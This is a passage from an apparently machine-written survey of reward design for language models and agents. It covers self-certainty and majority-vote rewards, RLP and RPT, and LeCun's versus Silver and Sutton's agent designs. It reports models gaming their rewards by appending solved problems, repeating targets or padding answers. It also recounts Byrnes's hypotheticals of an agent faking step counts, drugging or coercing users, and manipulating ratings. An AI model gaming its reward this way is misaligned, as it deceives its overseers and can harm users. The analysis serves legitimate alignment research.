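| Llama, 8 billion | 9.4% | 22.3% | 40.6% | 41.3% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.5% | 30.9% | 32.4% | 35.5% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 40.1% | 42.8% | 43.8% | 45.5% |
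| Qwen, 7 billion | 49.0% | 52.0% | 54.8% | 55.6% |

The unrewarded stage improved every model's average, but its final advantage over using rewards throughout was only 0.4 to 3.1 percentage points. Two of the six problem sets have only 30 and 40 questions. In the model with the largest advantage, five extra correct answers on these two sets account for 2.5 of the 3.1 points.

The gains in the unrewarded stage may also have little to do with exploration. The largest Llama model started with a lower score than the middle-sized one, which suggests that the starting scores partly reflect problems such as answers in the wrong format. A model could fix such problems by practising its own most common kind of answer, without learning any mathematics.

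Xiong and colleagues offer a proof that unrewarded training cannot make a model worse on average. The proof assumes that the tokens the model has come to favour, compared with a reference version of itself, tend to be the more useful ones. This is close to assuming that the model is already improving. The comparison with rats is also loose, because a rat that turns a corner finds out what is there, whereas a model that writes an unchecked answer learns nothing new about whether the answer is right.

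### Exploration in animals

Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, explains that in Tolman's theory, animals constantly correct their expectations about the world, whatever they want at the time. Like a language model in pretraining, they learn from surprise but do not necessarily seek it, so the theory does not require a curiosity reward.

Other experiments show that animals seek new experiences. Under some conditions, hungry rats explore an unfamiliar place instead of eating, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window, and have spent hours solving mechanical puzzles without food or any other external reward. Animals also keep exploring when it does not lead to food, whereas a learned association between exploring and food would fade.

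In 1957, William Dember and colleagues let rats run around a figure-eight track with a different pattern on the walls of each loop. Rats that first preferred the simpler loop often switched to the more complex one, but rats rarely switched the other way. Dember proposed that animals find a slightly more complex pattern interesting and a much more complex one confusing or even frightening. This fits a reward for learning progress better than one for prediction error, which would make pure noise the most attractive pattern. However, the experiment measured where the rats spent their time, not how much they learned there.

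Barto favours an older theory by the psychologist Robert White, in which animals explore to gain control over their surroundings and better predictions are only a means to that end. A monkey rewarded for control would keep practising with a latch until it could open it every time, whereas one rewarded only for predicting what the latch does would lose interest once it knew.

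## Rewards a language model computes from text or from its own confidence

Researchers have trained language models by rewarding them for thoughts that make real text easier to predict, or for confidence in their own answers. Neither reward requires human labels, so developers could apply both to far more material than people could grade. Both work in almost the opposite way to curiosity rewards, which an agent earns by finding things it cannot yet predict.

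### Rewarding thoughts that improve prediction

In ordinary pretraining, a model has to give its probabilities for the next token immediately, however hard that token is to work out. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, had the model write some reasoning first, which they call a thought. They then rewarded the thought for improving the prediction:

reward = ln p(actual next token, given the text and the thought) − ln p(actual next token, given the text alone)

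Because the next-token loss is −ln p, this reward is the loss without the thought minus the loss with it. Suppose a worked problem about a train contains "so it arrives at", and the next token is "4". Without a thought, the model gives "4" a probability of 0.25. A thought that works out the journey time and raises the probability to 0.5 gets a reward of ln 2, or about 0.69. A thought that uses the wrong departure time and lowers the probability to 0.125 gets about −0.69. A thought about the weather that leaves the probability at 0.25 gets 0.

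The same network writes the thought and makes the prediction that follows it. A slowly changing copy, the baseline, predicts without a thought. After each training step, each baseline weight becomes 99.9% of its old value plus 0.1% of the current model's, so after about 700 steps the original model's weights still make up half of the mix. Hatamizadeh and colleagues chose this lag as a compromise. A frozen baseline would become too different from the improving model for a useful comparison. They expected that having no lag would shrink the difference between the two predictions towards zero and encourage tricks. One such trick is that a model compared only with itself could gain by getting worse at predicting without a thought.

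The baseline does not, however, affect which thoughts the training algorithm favours, because the algorithm compares thoughts with one another. In the main experiments, the model writes 16 thoughts at the same point in the text, and the algorithm strengthens those whose reward is above the group's average. The baseline's prediction is the same for all 16, so it cancels out. Suppose the baseline gives the right token a probability of 0.5, and two thoughts lead to probabilities of 0.25 and 0.125. Their rewards are −0.69 and −1.39, which average −1.04. The algorithm therefore strengthens the better thought, although both made the prediction worse. Researchers can still use the baseline to see whether thinking helps.

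Thinking also takes a lot of compute. Each thought can be up to 2,048 tokens long, so generating 16 of them to predict one token of text can take almost 33,000 tokens. Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied the reward to only one randomly chosen token in each document.

### What RLP added

They tested RLP on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that had already been through ordinary pretraining. One copy received more ordinary pretraining on a billion tokens of text, and another received RLP on the same text. All versions then went through identical post-training. The scores are average percentages over a set of mathematics and science tests.

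| Version of Qwen3-1.7B | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| More ordinary pretraining | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| RLP | 36.0 | 42.5 |

RLP's lead over ordinary pretraining halved after post-training, from 5.2 points to 2.6. Hatamizadeh and colleagues nevertheless describe the gains as compounding with post-training.

RLP's extra computation does not explain the whole gain. In another comparison, the researchers gave ordinary pretraining 35 times as much text so that both methods used the same amount of computation. RLP still scored higher, 43.4 to 38.0, on a slightly different average. It also worked on ordinary web pages, which contain few worked solutions. But when the researchers limited thoughts to 64 tokens, the average fell to 11.5, below the untrained model's 34.2.

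The largest gain came from a model with 12 billion parameters. The researchers applied RLP, using 250 million tokens, to a copy saved shortly before ordinary pretraining ended. It scored 61.3, compared with 42.8 for the version that completed ordinary pretraining. After post-training, the scores were 68.1 and 65.3, which reduced the lead from 18.5 points to 2.8. The version without RLP scored higher under one of the two ways of scoring the science tests.

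Post-training alone raised the ordinary 12-billion-parameter model's score by 22.5 points, so most of RLP's early lead probably came from abilities that post-training would have brought out anyway. Tsilivis and colleagues' reward similarly brought out worked answers that their model could already write. RLP's smaller lead after post-training is better evidence that rewarding thoughts during pretraining adds something.

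### Reinforcement Pre-Training

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) had already proposed a simpler reward in a method called Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT). The model generates reasoning, then predicts the next token. The reward is 1 if the prediction matches the text and 0 if it does not.

RPT and RLP encourage different kinds of prediction. Suppose a sentence continues with "examples" 60% of the time and "steps" 40% of the time. Under RPT, a model that always guesses "examples" earns an average of 0.6, while one that guesses each word as often as it occurs earns 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so RPT favours always guessing the likelier word. RLP favours accurate probabilities. If a thought leads the model to give the two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the average ln p of the actual next word is −0.67. If the thought leads to 0.99 and 0.01, the average falls to −1.85, because ln p is very low whenever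 the next word is "steps".

Dong and colleagues started with a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason at length. They used reinforcement pre-training (RPT) to train it on competition mathematics problems and their solutions, skipping tokens that a small model could easily predict. Before this training, the model predicted the right token 41.6% of the time when it answered directly, but only 3.3% of the time when it reasoned first. After RPT, it was right 45.1% of the time. On the hardest tokens, it was right 23.8% of the time after RPT, compared with 20.4% when the original model answered directly.

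RPT also improved scores on whole problems. On 200 questions with checkable answers, the original model scored 51.2%, rising to 52.7% after further training with rewards for correct answers. The RPT model scored 56.3% before this further training and 58.3% after it. Continued ordinary pretraining on the same mathematics texts is a weak baseline for RPT, since it reduced the original model's score to 10.7%, perhaps because the model stopped reasoning at length.

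Hatamizadeh and colleagues later compared RLP and RPT on the small Qwen model. With equal computation, RLP averaged 42.9 and RPT 35.7, but with equal amounts of input text, the gap was only 1.7 points. The comparison may put RPT at a disadvantage because Dong and colleagues designed it for a model that could already reason, and they list training from an ordinary base model as future work.

Dong and colleagues prefer an all-or-nothing reward because it is harder to exploit. They report that an earlier method, which rewarded thoughts for being helpful, tended to produce thoughts that repeated the target token. RLP uses a similar reward. A lucky guess written into a thought can raise the probability of the right token as much as careful reasoning, although wrong guesses should lower the average reward.

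### The case for rewards from the start

RLP and RPT both begin with a model that has already learned from a vast amount of text. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, argue that this is too late to introduce rewards. Most text gives people's conclusions without the reasoning behind them. A model can often predict such text from superficial patterns, and relying on those patterns may limit what it can later learn from rewards. Han and colleagues want to use rewards to train models to reason before the models learn language.

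Han and colleagues' main analogy is the game of Go. AlphaGo learned to imitate human players before it learned from rewards, while AlphaZero learned from rewards alone and became the stronger player. The two programs also differed in other ways, so they ran a controlled comparison on a small 9 × 9 board. The program that learned only from rewards won every game against one that only imitated expert players. It won 66% of games against a program that imitated experts and then learned from rewards, with a penalty for departing from the imitated style. It won 92% when that penalty was five times as strong.

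Han and colleagues accept that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both programs could reach the same policy. The experiment therefore shows the drawbacks of the penalty more clearly than those of imitation. Han and colleagues reply that language models need such a penalty because without it the models drift into gibberish that still earns reward. But RLP and RPT both trained without one and improved their models, at least over fairly short runs.

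They also tested a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about which vectors are at right angles. Before training, it answered 89% of the test questions correctly. Training with rewards alone raised this to 93%. Training it to imitate bare answers before using rewards instead lowered it to 80%, because the model had stopped working through the problems. This is a good reason not to train a model on answers without reasoning, but it is weaker evidence against text prediction in general, because even the best version had ordinary pretraining.

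Their evidence that text prediction produces fragile reasoning comes from models released by 2024. Six of these models attempted simple programs in two obscure languages, with the rules in the prompt, and averaged about 12% in one language and 29% in the other. OpenAI's o1 did far better than the rest in the harder language. It was trained with rewards after text prediction, so its success also supports this usual order of training.

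Training with rewards from the start creates a severe exploration problem. If only one five-token answer earns a reward, a model that picks at random from 40,000 tokens will find it about once in 10²³ attempts. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, it would need about 100,000 attempts. Han and colleagues suggest starting with artificial puzzles that use a small vocabulary, then gradually expanding it. They acknowledge that the reasoning learned on puzzles might not transfer to language, and that the training could be too expensive.

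Go has a complete reward function because the only aim is to win. Nobody has an equally complete rule for judging a conversation or medical advice. A model trained to predict text doesn't need such a rule, because it learns from what people have already written.

### Rewarding confidence and agreement

A model's own outputs can supply a reward even when there is no text to compare them with. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use a measure called self-certainty. For each token of an answer, it measures how far the model's probabilities are from being equal:

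self-certainty = −(1/N) × [ln(N × p₁) + ln(N × p₂) + … + ln(N × p_N)]

Here N is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and p₁, p₂ and so on are their probabilities. The score for an answer is the average over all its tokens. With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a self-certainty of 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.51, and 0.99 and 0.01 give 1.61. Swapping the two probabilities doesn't change the score, so the model gets the same reward whether it is confident in the right token or the wrong one.

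Majority voting rewards agreement among a model's own answers. The model answers the same question several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If five of eight answers are 12, two are 14 and one is 10, each answer of 12 gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

Both rewards depend on confidence indicating correctness, which it often does. Zhao and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on 7,500 mathematics problems and compared these rewards with a reward for matching the known answers. The scores are percentages.

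| Reward | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Writing code | Predicting what code will output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Known answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority voting | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

In mathematics, training with majority voting as the reward worked nearly as well as training with the known answers. Self-certainty did better on code, which was not part of the training. Some of the improvement probably came from learning to answer in a usable form. A smaller model initially scored 0.2% on the school problems because it answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. Self-certainty training raised its score to 71.1%.

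Zhao and colleagues also found that a model can exploit the reward. When a fixed copy of the original model measured self-certainty, the model in training learned after about 100 steps to add a second, already solved problem to its answers. This raised its score, but its accuracy collapsed. They did not see this behavior when the scoring model changed along with the model in training. They concluded that this setup prevented exploitation, but later experiments did not support that conclusion.

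### Why the model becomes surer of what it already believed

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain what majority voting does to a model's answers. Training tries to increase the expected reward while limiting how far the model changes:

objective = expected reward − β × distance from the current model

The constant β (beta) sets the strength of the limit. The distance is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and with this measure the best new model has a simple form:

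new probability = old probability × e^(reward/β) / Z

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The majority answer has a reward of 1, so training multiplies its probability by e^(1/β) before this division. Every other answer has a reward of 0, and e⁰ is 1. If p is the share of the model's answers that agree with the majority, then

new p = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Suppose β is 1 and the majority answer starts with a share of 40%. Then e^(1/β) is about 2.72, and the new share is 1.09/(1.09 + 0.6), or 64%. Repeating the calculation gives 83% and then 93%. The table also shows a rival answer that starts at 35%.

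| Full updates | Majority answer | Rival answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |

These numbers are the same whether the majority answer is right or wrong. If the rival answer is correct, three full updates reduce the chance that it appears at least once in eight attempts from 97% to 28%. Once the correct answer stops appearing, voting cannot bring it back, and *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its name from this danger.

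He et al. call this process sharpening. They prove that the majority answer's share approaches 100%, assuming that the majority answer never changes and its share rises at every step. They extend the analysis to other rewards based on confidence or agreement.

The proof describes full updates better than real training, where each update goes only part of the way. The share can keep rising and still level off, for example by climbing from 40% towards 50% in ever smaller steps. The calculation also measures distance from the latest version of the model. If training used distance from the original model instead, the share in the example would stop at 64%. In practice, the penalty on this distance is often very weak. Zhao and colleagues used a β of 0.005, for which a single full update would multiply the majority's odds by e²⁰⁰.

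### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. tested majority voting as a reward by training Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, the model's scores on three competition tests matched or beat those of a model that learned from the correct answers. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, because its answers increasingly agreed on the wrong result. They tried many training settings with five different rewards, and performance eventually got worse in almost all cases. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

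One experiment on sharpening trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding answers in which the model gave its own tokens high probability. After 100 rounds, the model's preferred answer had changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred.

The rewards failed in different ways:

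| Reward | Easy way to increase it | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Give the same answer every time | Gradual loss of accuracy |
| Self-certainty | Make the probabilities less equal | Gradual loss of accuracy |
| Probability of the whole answer | Write fewer tokens | Very short answers |
| Average predictability of the tokens | Add predictable text | Repetition |

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a hundred-token answer about 0.00003, so using this probability as the reward strongly favors short answers. Averaging the log probabilities over the tokens removes this bias, but padding can then raise the reward. For example, if a 100-token answer has an average log probability of −0.5, adding 100 tokens of repetition with an average of −0.01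 raises the overall average to about −0.26 without improving the answer.

Self-certainty can also fail completely as a reward. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with Zhao and colleagues' method. Between steps 30 and 80, the model's average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 while its accuracy fell from 73.4% to zero. In one example, a model repeatedly listed and checked the divisors of 284 but left out 142, although it had calculated that 284/2 is 142. This answer had higher self-certainty than the one an earlier version of the model gave.

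Lu and colleagues slowed the decline by requiring broader evidence of confidence. Their method ranks an answer's tokens by self-certainty and divides the ranking into ten overlapping groups. One answer beats another if its self-certainty is higher in at least eight groups, and it earns a reward only if it beats at least three quarters of the answers it is compared with. Across 12 tests, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 45.3% at the end of training, compared with 39.2% before training and 43.5% for the best version trained on average self-certainty.

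This makes the reward harder to exploit, but a model can still be confidently wrong in all ten groups. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) makes the same criticism of safeguards for majority voting. These safeguards reduce the reinforcement of mistakes but still depend on the model's own answers.

He and colleagues trained seven models with majority voting and recorded the step at which each one collapsed, which ranged from 14 to 195. Models that lasted longer also tended to improve more when trained with correct answers. Measuring the time to collapse could therefore help developers choose which model to train. It required no answer key and used less than a fifth as many tokens as training with correct answers.

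### Why small sets of problems are safer

Collapse depends heavily on the number of training problems. In He and colleagues' experiments, models trained with majority voting on 32 or 128 problems remained stable for 600 steps, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. Majority voting is therefore safer for test-time training, in which a model trains on the problems it has to solve without seeing their answers. Training on 40 competition problems improved the model's scores on those problems and on a different competition, without collapse.

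In another experiment, the researchers chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. Training made the model settle firmly on those wrong answers, yet its scores on other tests improved. The researchers suggest that sharpening carries over to problems where the model's preferred answer is right. Learning to present answers properly could also raise scores. A model's test scores can therefore rise without it learning correct solutions to its training problems.

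He and colleagues think that training on a small set of problems changes the model only locally, while training on a large set changes its behaviour everywhere. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a later paper, argues that majority voting pushes the model towards one answer regardless of the question, because every question uses the same network. Suppose 7 is the majority answer to 30 of 500 problems. Rewarding 7 on those problems may make the model slightly more likely to give that answer to the others too. It may then become the majority answer to a few more problems, which would reinforce it further.

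*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reports an experiment that supports this explanation. Removing a direction of change shared by the problems prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. The collapse was also worse with more problems, which is hard to explain with a theory that treats each problem separately.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) excluded wrong majority answers from training and the model remained stable, so those answers still matter. This is compatible with the shared-answer explanation, because an answer that spreads from one problem to another will usually be wrong for the second problem. But excluding wrong answers requires knowing the right ones, so the experiment identifies a cause of instability without providing a way to prevent it without labels. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), which studies when majority votes can replace checked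 answers, still describes the conditions for success as unsettled.

### What can correct the model

RLP can correct a mistaken model because the next token in a real document does not depend on the model's predictions. Suppose a model gives a wrong date a probability of 0.6 and the document's date 0.3. A thought that raises the probability of the document's date to 0.5 gets a reward of ln(0.5/0.3), or 0.51. A thought that raises the wrong date's probability and lowers that of the document's date to 0.05 gets −1.79. Self-certainty could give the second thought the higher reward, because that thought makes the probabilities less equal.

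For this reason, He and colleagues classify the rewards in RLP and RPT as external, even though the model calculates RLP's reward. Training with these rewards resembles a young finch comparing its song with its tutor's. Rewarding confidence is more like letting the finch assume that whatever it sings most often is the tutor's song.

Training on a document can correct a model only towards what the document's author wrote. RLP's reward, like the next-token loss, does not depend on whether the text is true or kind.

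A model can also usefully correct some of its own mistakes by checking its work, if checking is easier than finding the answer. A study by He and colleagues tested this on puzzles in which a player combines numbers to reach a target. Checking that 6 × 4 + 1 equals 25 is much easier than finding that combination. The model's judgements became less accurate around step 200, as it began to exploit its own checking, but then recovered while its solutions kept improving. The smaller base model succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts the researchers tried, so the method depends on how well the model can judge.

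A model can get better at prediction or become more confident without learning what is worth wanting. Rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own answers could make it decisive without giving it any reason for its decision. For example, suppose it had to choose between the two appointment dates that Damasio's patient struggled to choose between, and it picked Tuesday 55% of the time. Training could make it pick Tuesday every time, even if Thursday would suit the patient better.

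## Two agent designs: LeCun's fixed costs and Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards

Two proposals for future AI systems differ in how they give an agent reasons to prefer one option over another. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, would build fixed drives into the agent. David Silver, who helped create AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton would reward the agent for measured results in the world and let its users influence which measurements count.

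### A built-in cost and a learned critic

LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes an agent made of connected modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, an actor proposes sequences of actions, and a world model predicts the states each sequence would lead to. A cost module rates those states by how much discomfort they would cause. This cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so the agent looks for the sequence with the lowest total.

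The cost of a state s has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁ × IC₁(s) + u₂ × IC₂(s) + …

TC(s) = v₁ × TC₁(s) + v₂ × TC₂(s) + …

IC is the intrinsic cost, and each of its terms is a built-in drive. In a robot, the terms could measure dangerous heat, too much force on the body or a low battery. LeCun also suggests terms that make the agent explore, seek human company and praise, and find people's pain unpleasant. Neither learning nor outside interference may change these terms, because he wants to keep the agent from drifting towards bad behaviour.

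TC, the trainable critic, estimates future intrinsic costs, so it is a value function for costs. The agent stores past states with the costs that followed them and trains the critic on these records. According to *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), changes in the critic represent the influence of culture, norms and other people. The agent could therefore have a fixed wish for praise while learning what people praise.

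The critic resembles the ability to judge an option in advance, which Damasio's patients seem to have lost. LeCun compares the fixed intrinsic cost to the amygdala, but Byrnes counts the amygdala among the parts of the brain that learn.

Another module, the configurator, prepares the rest of the agent for each task. Among other things, it sets the weights u and v.

### How a robot would choose a route

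Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel across a factory. The short route passes a furnace, and the long route uses more of the battery. Its intrinsic costs are heat, with a weight of 2, and battery use, with a weight of 1. The configurator has made delivery the current subgoal, so the critic adds a cost while the parcel is undelivered. The world model predicts two steps for each plan:

| Plan | Cost of step 1 | Cost of step 2 | Total |
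|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 2 × 3 (heat) + 1 (battery) + 1 (critic) = 8 | 1 (battery) | 9 |
| Long route | 2 (battery) + 2 (critic) = 4 | 3 (battery) | 7 |
| Stay at the dock | 4 (critic) | 4 (critic) | 8 |

The robot takes the first step of the long route, observes the result and plans again. Without the critic, the cost of staying at the dock would be zero, so the robot would never deliver a parcel.

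In most reinforcement learning, the reward comes from the environment, and the agent discovers it by acting. LeCun's agent has a built-in cost function, so it can rate a state it has never visited. If the cost function and the world model are smooth enough, the agent can also calculate how to improve a plan. For example, if the cost of driving is (speed − 2)², the slope at speed 5 is 2 × (5 − 2) = 6, so slowing down would lower the cost. An agent without this formula would have to try several speeds and compare the results, which is slow and can be dangerous.

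### What fixed costs leave open

The agent's behaviour can change even when the intrinsic costs are fixed, because the configurator can change their weights. If it lowers the weight on heat from 2 to 0.5, the cost of the short route drops from 9 to 4.5, and the robot drives past the furnace. LeCun warns that complicated adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make the drives hard to control, including those that serve as safety guardrails. He therefore suggests that the configurator should only change the weights. In this example, however, changing a weight is enough to disable a guardrail, so a designer would also have to set a minimum weight on heat.

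Planning is slow, so the agent also trains a policy to copy the planner's choices. When it acts from this policy, it uses neither the world model nor the cost module. A robot that had learned to follow a yellow line could therefore follow it past a newly installed furnace without accounting for the heat.

A third weakness is that the intrinsic cost depends on the output of a learned perception module. LeCun would let the cost influence how perception and the world model learn. Perception could then learn to reduce the cost by representing a hot room as cool, much as Byrnes's camper could learn to keep his eyes shut. Training perception only to predict future sensor readings would avoid this.

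It would still be hard to write a fixed rule that recognises human pain in whatever representation the agent has learned. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes argues that the design could lead to a kind and controllable AI, but only if somebody solves a hard technical problem centred on the intrinsic cost module.

### AMI Labs and guardrails

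LeCun now works on world models at his company AMI Labs, which has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he still considered large language models a dead end. In 2022 he wrote that such models were capable of only very limited reasoning. His argument is weaker now, because models that learn first from text and then from rewards have become much better at reasoning.

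The technical results so far concern the world model, which predicts an abstract description of the next scene instead of every pixel. Tech Times reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in May 2026 supported this training target but found current models still brittle. In September, AMI's Michael Rabbat said the company was in a "research and building phase" and did not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). The 2022 paper is therefore still the main guide to how LeCun would specify an agent's drives. It leaves open how the configurator would learn to divide a task into subgoals.

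LeCun's design included guardrails from the start. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists breaking hard-coded behavioural constraints as an intrinsic cost, alongside damage to the agent. In October 2026, LeCun blamed recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the restricted environments in which developers run agents (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He also said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Even if he is right about the incidents, they are little evidence about his guardrails, because a better sandbox limits what an agent can reach, while a guardrail in the cost module has to change what the agent tries to do.

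### Rewards from consequences

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, object to how developers use human preferences to train language models, because raters usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. An agent trained on these ratings cannot discover a strategy that the raters underestimate.

Silver and Sutton would use grounded rewards, which measure the consequences of the agent's actions. A language tutor could get its reward from exam results, and an agent that designs materials could get its reward from measurements of their strength. People can supply grounded rewards too, for example by eating a cake and reporting how it tasted. An expert's prediction that the cake will be good, based only on the recipe, isn't grounded because it prejudges the result. The agent would keep learning for months or years, so it could also learn from delayed effects.

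Silver and Sutton's best example is AlphaProof, a program that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more while interacting with a proof checker. This is good evidence that experience can take a system beyond its human examples. But a proof checker checks exactly whether a proof is valid, and few measurements of health or education are nearly as reliable.

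A general assistant also needs different rewards for different users. Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that takes a record of the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs the reward as a single number. The agent changes its behaviour to get more of this reward. Feedback from the user adjusts the network so that the rewarded behaviour makes the user more satisfied. Singh and colleagues' search for optimal rewards had the same two levels, but used fitness instead of user satisfaction.

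One of Silver and Sutton's examples is a user who asks to get fitter. Suppose the network starts with this rule:

reward = 1 × fall in resting heart rate + 1 × extra hours of sleep + 0.5 × extra thousands of steps

The agent compares two plans:

| | Early-morning runs | Evening walks |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in resting heart rate (beats per minute) | 6 | 3 |
| Change in sleep (hours per night) | −1 | +0.5 |
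| Extra steps per day | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Reward at first | 7 | 4.5 |
| Reward after the weight on sleep rises to 5 | 3 | 6.5 |

The agent first recommends the runs. After the user reports feeling exhausted, the network learns to give sleep a weight of 5, and the agent recommends the walks instead. The user did not have to choose any weights or know in advance that sleep would be a problem.

### Ineffable Intelligence

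Silver left Google DeepMind and launched Ineffable Intelligence in London to pursue learning from experience. According to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation and later hired six researchers and managers whom it calls cofounders. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, has used AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms.

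Huang and Lin, two investors in Ineffable Intelligence, describe its planned system in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as a "superlearner" that will discover all its knowledge through experience, without pretraining. This goes further than AlphaProof, which started from human proofs. Ineffable has disclosed much more about its funding, staff and general method than about which rewards it will use.

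On safety, Silver says that training agents in simulations will let researchers see how the agents treat others, including less intelligent ones (*The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*). Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, who cofounded a separate company, Oak Lab, argue that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator (Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*). If they are right, good behaviour in Silver's simulations would be limited evidence of how an agent would behave outside them.

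### Whether reward is enough

In 2021, Silver, Sutton and two colleagues proposed the "reward is enough" hypothesis, that intelligence and its associated abilities can emerge from maximising reward. A simple goal can require many skills if the environment is complex. For example, an agent rewarded only for a café's profits would have to learn to cook, order stock and talk to customers.

LeCun answers that reward is not enough, because a single number contains little information. An agent that predicts the next scene as 1,000 numbers gets 1,000 errors to learn from, but only one reward. He expects an agent to get most of its knowledge from prediction and little from reward. Drives would still determine how the agent uses that knowledge.

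AlphaZero is evidence for Silver and Sutton's view in settings where an agent can play millions of games under exact rules. Language models fit LeCun's view better because they learn a great deal from prediction before they receive any reward, although he rejects their method of predicting the next token.

The hypothesis is about what an agent can learn to do, not whether people can direct it. Silver and Sutton accept that pursuing a single signal does not seem to suit an assistant that has to serve many users' goals, so they propose the adjustable reward network.

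A Markov reward depends only on the present situation and action, not on what happened earlier. In 2021, David Abel and colleagues proved that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks. For these tasks, no Markov reward makes all the acceptable policies better than the unacceptable ones.

A small example shows why. A robot drives down two streets in turn. It may keep left or right, as long as it keeps to the same side in both. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for driving on the left and right in the first street, and L₂ and R₂ the rewards in the second. The two acceptable policies earn L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂. The two unacceptable ones earn L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂. Both pairs add up to the same total:

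(L₁ + L₂) + (R₁ + R₂) = (L₁ + R₂) + (R₁ + L₂)

If both acceptable policies earned more than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right, which is impossible. Discounting the second street does not change this, because it only multiplies L₂ and R₂ by the same factor.

The problem disappears if the robot's description of its situation includes the side it used in the first street, because the designer can then give a reward of 1 for using the same side again. LeCun's cost is a function of the current state, so his agent would need to keep this memory in its state. Silver and Sutton's network receives a record of past interactions, so it could already express the rule, but it would still have to learn it from user feedback.

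### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful future AI will probably learn from experience. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that their adjustable reward would not make such an agent safe. He describes several ways a very capable agent could exploit a fitness goal, as in the numerical example above.

An agent could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker. An extra 100,000 steps a day would add 50 to the reward, whichever exercise plan the user followed. If the user objected and the weight on steps fell to 0, the agent could drug the user to produce five more hours of sleep, which would add 25. If the network stopped counting sleep as well, the agent could force the user to exercise until their resting heart rate dropped. Rewarding the user's satisfaction directly would give the agent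 a reason to threaten or manipulate the user into giving good ratings.

Byrnes imagines a network that sets the weights for 100 measurements. He argues that even a perfect method for choosing the weights does not help if every possible combination leads to dangerous behaviour.

The argument is strong against weighted sums, because any positive weight on a measurement also rewards faking it. It is weaker against a network that sees everything the agent does. Such a network could learn that steps do not count when the tracker is on a paint shaker, but people would have to notice this trick, or a similar one, to teach it. Byrnes acknowledges that Silver and Sutton's description is vague and that he may have misread it. He expects that any second learning system inside the reward would change how the agent games it but not stop the gaming. He supports this with examples rather than a proof, and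 challenges the designers to write a reward function in which he cannot find a flaw.

The danger also depends on what the agent can do. A fitness app that can only send messages cannot drug anyone, but Byrnes is concerned with much more capable agents that make long-term plans in the real world.

He expects these agents to be ruthless because they would lack two sources of kindness: the innate social drives that most people have, and the human text from which language models pick up much of their behaviour. An agent rewarded only for measurements could understand exactly what a person feels without caring about it. Ineffable plans to do without pretraining, which would remove the influence of human text, so any concern for people would have to come from the rewards.

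### Whether feedback can correct errors in time

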